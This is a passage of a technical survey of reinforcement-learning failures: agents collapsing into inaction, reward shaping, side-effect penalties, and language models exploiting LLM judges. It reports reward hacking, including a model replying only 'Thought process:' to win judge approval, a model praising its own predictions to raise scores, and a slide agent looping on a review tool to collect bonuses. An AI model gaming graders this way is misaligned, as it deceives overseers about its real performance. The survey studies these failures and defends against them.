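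Other remedies interrupt the feedback between the model and its labels. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by using the starting model's majority answers as fixed labels. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also avoided collapse for three passes through the data. If some labels are available, a team can stop training when held-out accuracy peaks, and holding out 1% of the problems was enough to find that point. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote.

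A bonus for rare answers can keep alternatives from disappearing, but only if it is large enough. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates that, in a simplified model with one leading answer, the weight on the bonus must exceed 1/ln(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts per problem. For 16 attempts this is 0.37. The weight must be about two to three times larger if the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the paper's mathematics experiment, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. The paper also proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so if the most probable answer is wrong, it remains the most probable.

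## Reward design: agents that learn to do nothing

An agent can collapse into doing nothing even when finishing its task earns more reward than staying idle. Failed attempts can lower its reward, while waiting often carries no penalty, so an agent that is still bad at its task may learn to stop trying before it has had enough practice to improve.

### When acting pays

Suppose an agent can attempt a task or wait. A success earns 1, a failure costs λ, and every attempt costs c whatever the result. Waiting earns 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting pays on average only if

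p − (1 − p)λ − c > 0.

With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, a trained agent with p = 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 per attempt, so it should act. A beginner with p = 0.05 earns 0.05 − 0.95 − 0.1 = −1.0. The break-even point is p = (λ + c)/(1 + λ), which is 0.55 here.

Let q be the probability that the agent makes an attempt. Its average reward is q times the value of an attempt, which is −1.0 for the beginner, so training lowers q. Training also pushes p upwards, but with strength q(1 + λ), which shrinks as attempts become rare. At q = 0 the beginner earns 0, and any small increase in q lowers its reward. Doing nothing is therefore a local optimum, even though an agent that kept practising could eventually earn 0.5.

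GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the agent acts in one of 16 samples and waits in the other 15, a success gets an advantage of +3.87 and a failure gets −3.87, however small the penalty is. With λ = 0.01 and no action cost, the beginner's average reward per attempt is about +0.04, so acting is better than waiting. But 19 of its 20 attempts fail, and each failure discourages acting as strongly as a success encourages it. When attempts are this rare, any penalty moves the break-even success rate to p = 0.5. Versions of GRPO that skip the division do not have this problem.

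One remedy is to increase the penalty as the agent improves. The largest penalty that still leaves acting worthwhile is (p − c)/(1 − p). With c = 0.1, that is 0.125 at p = 0.2, 0.8 at p = 0.5 and 3.5 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.05, the action cost alone exceeds the expected reward, so the team has to remove that cost too, or first raise p with demonstrations or easier tasks.

Another remedy is to penalize the agent at every step, which works because the penalty also applies when the agent does nothing. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recommends this for tasks that end only when the agent reaches the goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal wanders at random until it gets there, while one penalized at each step tends to avoid actions it has already tried. If the agent can end the episode itself, the same penalty teaches it to do so immediately.

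### A penalty for invalid actions

Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, tested a failure penalty in a simulator of attacks on computer networks. Their agent played the attacker in a ten-machine network with no defender. To take over another machine, it had to choose the "connect" action and specify details such as the target, the port and the credentials. Many combinations are invalid. The team's code replaced each invalid action with a random valid one, and they compared three ways of scoring the agent's mistake:

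| Reward after an invalid action | Score of the trained agent |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

The agent penalised for invalid actions never chose "connect". It kept to actions that were always valid, although they earned nothing. When an invalid action scored 0 instead, the agent lost nothing by trying "connect", so it kept trying and learned which combinations worked.

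The drop to 0 is far too large to be noise. The difference between 283 and 359 is less certain, because an agent trained with the zero-reward rule averaged 321 in a later evaluation.

The environment can also keep an untrained agent from improving. In another experiment, Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, and the game ended whenever the defender shut down too much of the network. The untrained defender did this often, so the attacker rarely got past its opening moves. After training, the attacker scored only 6 even with no defender present, while an attacker that acted at random had scored 61 in much shorter games. When the team let games continue after these shutdowns, the attacker scored 310 without a defender in one evaluation and 118 in another.

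### The slide-making agent that only reviewed

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, describe a collapse in which the reward went up the whole time. They used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make business presentations. The agent receives a brief and has up to 35 turns. On each turn it calls one of 14 tools, for example to search the web, create a slide, review the deck or finish.

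The environment rewards each tool call with the change in the deck's quality score, which runs from 0 to 1. It adds 0.01 if the call succeeded or 0.1 if the agent finished successfully, and subtracts 0.02 if the call failed. The reward function for GRPO penalized failures more heavily, giving −1 for a failed call and −2 for output that the program could not parse as a tool call. The review tool always returns success, even if the deck has no slides.

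| Model | Average training reward around that time | Deck quality | Briefs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.95 | 0.544 | 34 of 48 |
| Step 200 | −0.66 | 0.724 | 46 of 48 |
| Step 300 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1,000 | about −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At step 200 the small model reached 91% of the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, the much larger model that had supplied its demonstrations. At step 300 it made two useful calls and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000 it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, collecting a bonus of 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total.

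A better policy than the loop existed. Under the environment's scoring, a typical deck from step 200 would earn about 0.72 for quality, 0.1 for finishing and 0.2 for about 20 successful calls, or roughly 1.0 in total. But during training, each productive call risked a −1. If a new slide adds 0.1 to the quality score (roughly 0.724 divided by seven slides), calling the slide tool beats calling the review tool only when the slide call succeeds more than 91% of the time.

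Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame three features of the run:

- **The bonus.** Paying 0.01 for any successful call made a tool that cannot fail attractive.
- **No KL penalty.** Nothing pulled the model back towards its starting behaviour, which had completed 71% of the briefs.
- **Groups of two.** When GRPO compares only two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. A lead of 0.01 therefore pushes the model as hard as a lead of 2.

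They did not remove these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The −1 reward for failed calls, which is not on the list, may have mattered as much as the bonus.

The average reward misled the team because a model can raise it just by making fewer failed calls. Between steps 200 and 300 it rose from −0.66 to −0.38, while completions fell from 96% to zero. Rewards still varied widely around step 300, which the team first took as a sign of healthy variety. On inspection, they found that the variation came from remnants of the original model's behaviour, and that the highest rewards, which were 0, came from successful review calls.

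For future runs they suggest a penalty or shrinking bonus for tools that only report status, a KL penalty, and groups of four to eight. Another option is to penalize repetition. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount whenever an action returns an observation the agent has already seen in the episode. This would penalize the review loop, as long as the comparison ignores the number of turns left, which the slide environment prints after every call. An agent that can end the episode early could still avoid the penalty by quitting.

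### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe their reward as potential-based shaping, a type of bonus that cannot change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that rates how promising each state s is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

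where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses therefore add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy receives that amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

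Suppose an agent starts five steps from its goal, with a potential of minus the distance and γ = 0.99. A step closer gives a bonus of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back gives 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The discounted bonuses add up to 5 whether the agent paces between these two positions forever or walks straight to the goal, so the two policies' returns differ only by the reward at the goal. A cruder bonus of 1 for each step closer, with no penalty for stepping back, would give about 50 for pacing and 4.9 for walking to the goal.

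*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse of the 1999 theorem, which is that essentially no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The slide agent's 0.01 for reviewing a deck does not have the required form. Reviewing leaves the deck unchanged, so without discounting it should earn no bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

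The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a final state's potential has to be zero because no next step subtracts it. A time limit causes a similar problem. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the leftover term then depends on where the agent is when time runs out. With γ = 0.99, that term is 4% of the final potential after 324 steps and 70% after 35.

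### What shaping does not guarantee

A bonus can leave the best policy unchanged and still make it harder to find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid while seeing only the squares near them. To reach the goal, agents had to pass through a gap in a wall in one task and a gap in a strip of lava, which ended the episode on contact, in the other. They ran ten random seeds for each condition.

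On the lava task, a potential based on the shortest path to the goal sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance did not help and more than doubled lava deaths early in training. The rule about final states probably explains the deaths. Halfway to the goal, the potential is about −0.5. A step into lava resets it to zero, which earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only +0.12. This advantage disappears over a whole episode, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds mainly to the immediate reward. In another 20 runs, none of the agents learned the task when given a crude bonus for getting closer.

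Shaping can reward an agent for standing still. When the potential Φ is negative, an agent that stays in place receives (γ − 1)Φ per step, which was 0.01 at the starting square in this experiment. Over the full 324 steps, that adds up to 3.24 before discounting. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives about 1.1 in bonuses and 0.94 for the task, or roughly 2.0. The successful agent has the higher discounted return, but the idle one would rank higher on a chart of undiscounted episode totals.

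Some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smallest field of view got stuck in loops on the wall task and never learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the reward for standing still was responsible by adding a constant to the potential, which turned that reward into a small penalty. The loops remained, so the reward for standing still cannot be the only cause.

Leaving out bonuses is also risky because an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on a simple strategy game. Agents rewarded only for producing combat units averaged 0.00 units over ten runs. Extra rewards for gathering resources and constructing buildings raised the average to 9.57, but those agents gathered every resource on the map before producing any units, which would be fatal against an early attack.

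Their solution trains a helper agent on the extra rewards. The main agent learns only from the true reward, but at first it can copy the helper's actions. Some main agents still failed to learn. Huang and Ontañón suspected that updates from games without any reward made the policy settle too early, so they tried skipping those updates. The average rose from 2.95 to 9.48 units in one setting but fell from 8.31 to 6.96 in another.

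### Penalties for breaking rules

An agent penalized for breaking safety rules can also learn to do nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied language-model agents that have to follow rules such as checking a precondition before acting or avoiding destructive commands. When agents were penalized for violations but not rewarded for finishing the task, task success fell to zero on every seed. They call this the inaction trap. Because results varied a lot for larger models, they report the pattern without exact effect sizes.

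Agents that are rewarded for finishing the task can also learn to do nothing. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, as often happens early in training, the attempts' scores differ only by the penalty. An attempt that does nothing breaks no rules, so it gets the top score.

Li and Shi recommend keeping the reward for finishing the task as the main signal. They recommend penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. Each penalty for breaking a rule should come with a reward for the action that follows it. A few demonstrations make sure the model tries that action at all.

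The test used command-line tasks and a model with 4 billion weights. With the penalty, violations fell to 0.66 per episode, from 3.71 with training on outcomes alone. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent had not become passive. Task success was low, at 10% with the penalty and 12% without, a difference within the noise. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much such penalties would hurt the performance of an agent that is good at its task.

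### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list every harm an agent might do. A robot that takes the shortest path across a room may break a vase that its reward does not mention. Some researchers therefore penalise changes to the environment in general. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe, the agent receives at each step

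task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how different the two states are and β sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. An idle agent matches this baseline exactly and pays nothing, so a plan is worth carrying out only if its task reward exceeds β times its impact.

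Suppose a careless plan earns 10 and has an impact of 5, and a careful plan earns 8 and has an impact of 2. The careless plan scores best when β is below 0.67, the careful plan between 0.67 and 4, and doing nothing above 4, so the designer has a wide range of good values. Now suppose the environment is chaotic, so even the careful plan has an impact of 4.8. The careless plan then scores best up to β = 2 and doing nothing above that, so no value of β makes the agent choose the careful plan.

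*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses this problem. Even when a good range of β exists, it can be narrow, so a team that starts with a high β and lowers it in fixed steps until the agent acts may jump straight from inaction to harm. The incentive to do nothing also gets stronger as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of the changes their actions will cause.

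A strict constraint can rule out useful work altogether. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable. The agent could never make an omelette, however large the reward, because breaking an egg can't be undone.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measured the trade-off in a grid game where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns without disturbing the green ones. The penalty counted every cell that differed from its starting value. The team raised the penalty slowly during training so the agents could learn the task first. Episodes ended after about 1,000 steps if the agent had not left the level.

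| Task | β | Share of the task done | Average steps | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, stable board | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 |
| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 980 | 0.13 |
| Remove, board with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 |

On the stable board, β = 1.0 was a tolerable compromise. On the board with random growth, the only agent that caused almost no damage completed very little of its task. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

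An agent may still be active during a long episode. On the board with random growth, the agent with β = 0.5 destroyed new cells because each one made the board differ from its starting state. Measured disruption to the randomly growing patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The inaction baseline avoids this fault because the new cells would have appeared without the agent.

### The freezing robot

Robots that move through crowds can stop for a similar reason, even without any training. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem. A robot predicts where each pedestrian might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. In a dense crowd the predictions cover all the free space, so every path looks unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

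Suppose the robot will only take a path that is at least 95% likely to be clear, and each of 20 pedestrians has an independent 5% chance of blocking it. The path is clear with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the robot waits. Even if better predictions cut each pedestrian's chance to 1%, the path would be clear with probability 82%, and the robot would still wait.

Trautman and Krause argued that the mistake is treating pedestrians as if they ignored the robot. People normally make room for each other, and a robot that accounts for this can find a path. If their cooperation lowers the chance of a conflict to 0.2% per pedestrian, the path is clear with probability 96% and the robot can go. This solution doesn't change the safety threshold, so a team with a frozen robot should check the robot's predictions before accepting more risk.

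### When waiting is right

Doing nothing is sometimes the right choice. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time, cannot improve, and does real damage when it fails should not act. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value of the outcome with no agent deployed as the threshold between helpful and harmful performance. An agent below that threshold does harm even if it completes some tasks. Doing nothing is also right when the task calls for no change, as in the customer-service request for a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

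Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driving agent does nothing. A penalty based on the inaction baseline then compares the results of the agent's actions with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. For these tasks, the baseline should be a simple safe policy, such as following the road.

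A team can test whether an agent is right to wait by sampling tasks on which it chose to wait, forcing it to attempt them in a simulator, and measuring its success rate. They then put that rate into the inequality, along with a penalty that reflects how harmful a failure really is, which may differ from the penalty used in training. With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, a forced success rate of 60% gives 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the agent should have acted.

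If the forced success rate is too low, the next step is to give the same tasks to an expert, a scripted program or a stronger model. If any of them earns more than waiting, the task is worth attempting, and the agent probably needs more practice or a smaller penalty. If none does, waiting may well be the best available choice. Comparing the agent's behavior across tasks also helps, because a collapsed agent waits on all of them, even the easy ones, instead of only some.

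### What to log

**Action frequencies.** The team should count how often the agent uses each action, including those it never uses. The network agent's count for "connect" would have been zero, which would have shown the problem directly. The slide agent used one tool for at least 33 of its 35 calls at step 300, when its average reward was still rising.

**Steps that change the environment** are actions after which the environment differs from what it would have been without them, ignoring clocks and turn counters. For the slide agent, their share was at most 2 in 35 at step 300 and zero at step 1,000. A healthy share can be well below 100%, because searching and reading are useful too. The good checkpoint, for example, used about 22 turns to make seven slides. Healthy shares vary by task, so the share from an expert or an earlier checkpoint is a better reference than a fixed threshold. A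 high share does not prove that an agent is useful, because an agent can keep making harmful changes, as the *SafeLife* agent did when it kept destroying new cells.

The team should choose checkpoints by task completion rate and plot that rate on the same chart as the reward. It should also log each part of the reward separately. At step 1,000, the slide agent's return of 0.35 came entirely from bonuses for successful calls, not from deck quality.

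**Return against the null policy.** A null policy does nothing or always takes the same harmless action. In the slide agent's training, a policy that only called the review tool would have scored about 0. The agent's average reward rose from −0.95 and levelled off at about −0.1. A reward that rises towards the null policy's score and then stops suggests that the agent has learned to avoid penalties without learning the task. The comparison should use the same discounting as the training objective, because undiscounted totals can favour an idle agent, as they did in the grid experiment.

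## Reinforcement learning of language models: fixed replies that satisfy the grader

Simple code can check a number but not a paragraph explaining why a chemical reaction releases heat. To train a model on questions that need written explanations, teams often use another language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, a reference answer and the reply from the model being trained, then outputs "yes" or "no", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. If the judge outputs "yes" to some fixed reply on most questions, the model can get more reward by repeating that reply than by trying to answer.

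### The run that ended in "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed to a nearly constant reply. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The average reply shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model replied with only "Thought process:" 94% of the time, and most of its other replies were similar openings with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

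With this mix of replies, a single reply gives at most about 0.34 nats of information about which question it answers. If each of the 5,000 questions had its own reply, the figure would be 8.5 nats.

The run's KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01, was too weak to prevent this. A model that always gives one reply has a divergence of −ln p from the starting model, where p is the probability that the starting model gave that reply. If p was one in 100,000, the divergence is 11.5 nats and the penalty is about 0.12. If honest attempts score 0.4 on average and the fixed reply scores 0.9, switching to the fixed reply still increases the reward after the penalty. The penalty would need a strength of about 0.04 to cancel the gain, and more if the starting model gave the reply more often.

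### Auditing the judge

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten existing judges on ten replies that contain no answer, including a blank space and generic openings. Every "yes" is therefore a false positive. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. The table shows eight of the judges, all from 2024 or 2025. General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that other teams trained to grade answers.

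| Judge | Blank reply on MATH | Average, all replies and benchmarks | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.4% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.2% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

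The usual check on a judge, comparing its grades with human grades on ordinary replies, would have missed this. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 replies from an ordinary model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But those replies were attempts to answer the question, and training can push a model towards replies that no ordinary model gives. An audit of the judge therefore has to include empty and generic replies, just as a benchmark has to be tested with fixed replies.

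A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights had good agreement and fairly few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion had more false positives. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the reply.

Tests that removed the question from the judge's prompt support this idea. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges of open-ended answers also often need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

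Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts gave mixed results. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Repairing the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed the judge by adding examples of non-answers to its training data. They took the 160,000 graded replies used to train Multi-sub RM and sampled 20,000 of the questions. For each, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task, and labelled it wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples. The new judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1%, with a worst case of 2.9%, although the added examples included none of the ten test replies. Its kappa with human graders was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to output "no" more often.

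Most of the improvement came from ordinary grading data. The same 7B model averaged 12.6% without training on the original 160,000 examples and 1.1% with it, although a different prompt may explain part of that drop. The 20,000 truncated answers helped most in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Zhao and colleagues do not report a training run with the repaired judge, so it is unknown whether the repair prevents the collapse. Ten fixed replies test the judge less severely than a training run would, because training samples many thousands of replies and reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Even if the judge rarely accepts a fixed reply, this can matter on hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time and the judge accepts a fixed reply 2.9% of the time, the fixed reply earns more reward on average.

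*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a milder form of the problem. The team trained models to predict a computer's response to an action, such as the output of a terminal command, and a judge scored each prediction for qualities such as accuracy and realism. The model learned to add sentences praising its own prediction, which raised the score without improving the prediction.

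The team made three changes:

- **Code-based checks.** Programs that test for exact correctness supplied a tenth of the combined reward.
- **Exact matching.** The judge compared predictable parts of the output with the true output word for word, so praise there earned nothing.
- **Hidden reasoning.** The judge saw only the final prediction, not the reasoning that led to it.

### Reasoning that ignores the question

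A model can also write long and varied reasoning that has little to do with the question. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse. It studied language-model agents, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, that write out their reasoning before each action. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them.

Teams often monitor training with entropy, which measures how varied a model's output is. Wang and colleagues split the total entropy into two parts:

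H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Here X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the variety of reasoning across all prompts, and H(Z|X) is the variety among repeated attempts at the same prompt. I(X;Z), the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt.

Suppose there are 16 equally common prompts. One model picks at random from 16 stock paragraphs whatever the prompt, and another writes a single distinctive paragraph for each prompt. Both have a total entropy of ln 16 = 2.77 nats, which is all H(Z|X) for the first model and all I(X;Z) for the second. A monitor that tracks H(Z|X) would give a higher reading for the first model, which is the collapsed one.

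Wang and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one prompt vary | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Attempts at one prompt are alike | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The "Thought process:" model was in low-entropy collapse. An entropy alarm would detect that, but it would also go off for compressed reasoning and miss template collapse.

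A format check would also miss template collapse. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, nearly every output had the required format even though the outputs depended little on the inputs.

### The in-batch test for input dependence

The exact mutual information is impractical to compute for long texts, so Wang and colleagues test whether a piece of reasoning can be matched to the prompt that produced it:

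1. Take P prompts from the current training batch, with G samples of reasoning for each.
2. For each sample, compute the log-probability that the model would write exactly that text after each of the P prompts.
3. Find the prompt that gives the sample its highest log-probability. Count a success if that is the prompt it came from.
4. Divide the number of successes by P × G and compare the result with chance, which is 1/P.

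Chance is 1.56% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with the 8 prompts in the study's main runs. The following made-up example has three prompts and one sample for each:

| Sample written for | Log-probability after A | After B | After C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −40 | −46 | −47 | A, correct |
| Prompt B | −52 | −45 | −50 | B, correct |
| Prompt C | −38 | −41 | −39 | A, wrong |

The test matches two of the three samples correctly, or 67%, compared with 33% by chance. Only comparisons within a row matter. The sample for C is matched incorrectly because it fits prompt A slightly better than its own prompt, even though it is more probable than the sample for B.

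The same numbers also give an estimate of the mutual information. Each sample contributes its log-probability under its own prompt minus the logarithm of its average probability over all three prompts. The three contributions are 1.10, 1.09 and −0.25, which average 0.65 nats out of a possible ln 3 = 1.10. If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, every row contains three equal numbers and the estimate is zero.

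The test will pass reasoning that copies a name from the prompt and then continues with stock text, and it can fail good reasoning when two prompts are nearly identical. It also doesn't cover the final action or answer, so it could miss the majority-vote models that answered "1" to every problem. Running it separately on the answer tokens would address that case.

The number of scores the test requires grows with the square of the number of prompts. With 16 samples per prompt, 8 prompts require 1,024 scores and 64 prompts require 65,536, so a team may prefer to run the test on part of a batch.

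### How well input dependence predicts success

Wang and colleagues compared these measures with task success across runs that differed in their entropy bonus, KL penalty and choice of training prompts. The best measure of input dependence had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

This is moderate evidence for measuring input dependence. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking of runs, and it is the highest from several versions of the measure. Some of it may also come from the choice of training prompts, which affected both input dependence and success. The entropy correlations are close to zero, which suggests that entropy is a poor predictor of success, not that high entropy is harmful. A correlation of −0.14 would need about 200 independent runs to reach the usual 5% significance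 level, compared with about 26 for one of 0.39.

Some individual runs also don't fit the pattern. In one comparison on Sokoban, selecting training prompts by reply length gave the highest in-batch accuracy, 91%, but only 16% task success. The run with the highest task success, 45%, had an in-batch accuracy of 36%.

The timing is more persuasive, because input dependence in the baseline run fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. A falling input-dependence score is therefore a good reason to inspect a run, but not a good basis for choosing between checkpoints.

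### Low reward variance as the proposed cause

Wang and colleagues blame zero-variance prompts and those close to it, where the reward gives little direction for learning. For a prompt x, they prove that

size of the reward gradient ≤ C × √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards across attempts and C depends on the model but not on the rewards. The regularisers, meaning the KL penalty and an entropy bonus that pays the model for varied output, don't depend on the rewards, so they keep acting on such prompts.

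To test this, the team sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the regularisers stayed flat. They then trained four agents on Sokoban, each on one quarter of the prompts at every step:

| Prompts used | Task success | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
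| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

These results support the link between low variance and poor training, but the role of the regularisers is less certain. An entropy bonus could reduce input dependence, I(X;Z), which equals the total variety, H(Z), minus the variety within each prompt, H(Z|X). If the bonus raises the variety within each prompt by 0.5 nats but the total by only 0.2, input dependence falls by 0.3 nats.

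The KL penalty is a less likely cause because it pulls the model towards its starting point. Wang and colleagues prove that a model close enough to its starting point keeps nearly the same input dependence. They also report that input dependence stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy, contrary to what their explanation would suggest.

Noise is another possible cause. When rewards are nearly tied, small chance differences determine which attempts training reinforces, and GRPO magnifies these differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues found sizeable reward gradients even on prompts with almost no reward variance, where the gradient contains very little useful information.

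The way a team builds its training data can have a similar effect. The Qwen Team initially made each turn of a recorded session a separate training sample, so samples from the same session shared long identical beginnings. Training collapsed quickly, which the team connects to earlier work in which reward variance disappeared. The team solved the problem by using only one turn from each session.

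### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* is to train only on the prompts with the most reward variance. At each step, the method ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, usually 90%.

Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 10. The first two together reach 9, so the *RAGEN-2* filter keeps them and drops the other six. *DAPO*'s filter would drop only the three prompts with zero variance. As more prompts become uninformative during training, the *RAGEN-2* filter keeps fewer.

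The table shows the change in peak task success, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| DAPO | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

FrozenLake is a navigation game on slippery ice, and the last two tasks are mathematical. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The gains on mathematics are small partly because the models already solved more than 90% of those problems without the filter.

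The Sokoban result for the 3B model appears in several of the paper's comparisons, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary. Peak success ranged from 13% to 17% without the filter and from 24% to 38% with it, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the ranges don't overlap. In one set of tests, the filter also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer samples entered the gradient calculation.

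The filter helps most when some prompts have much higher variance than others. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings, where the filter helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting, where the filter lowered success by 5 points. Three settings are too few to set a threshold, but the calculation needs only one batch.

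High variance can also come from chance. When the researchers made FrozenLake's moves 80% to 100% random, the filter's advantage disappeared. Filtering can't fix a bad judge either, because a fixed reply that the judge accepts on some attempts and rejects on others would also produce high variance.

### Shrinking replies

Reply length is easy to log, and it can change before accuracy does. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a GRPO run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single geometry problem. The grader checked only the final answer, and it rewarded one attempt that gave the correct number with no reasoning.

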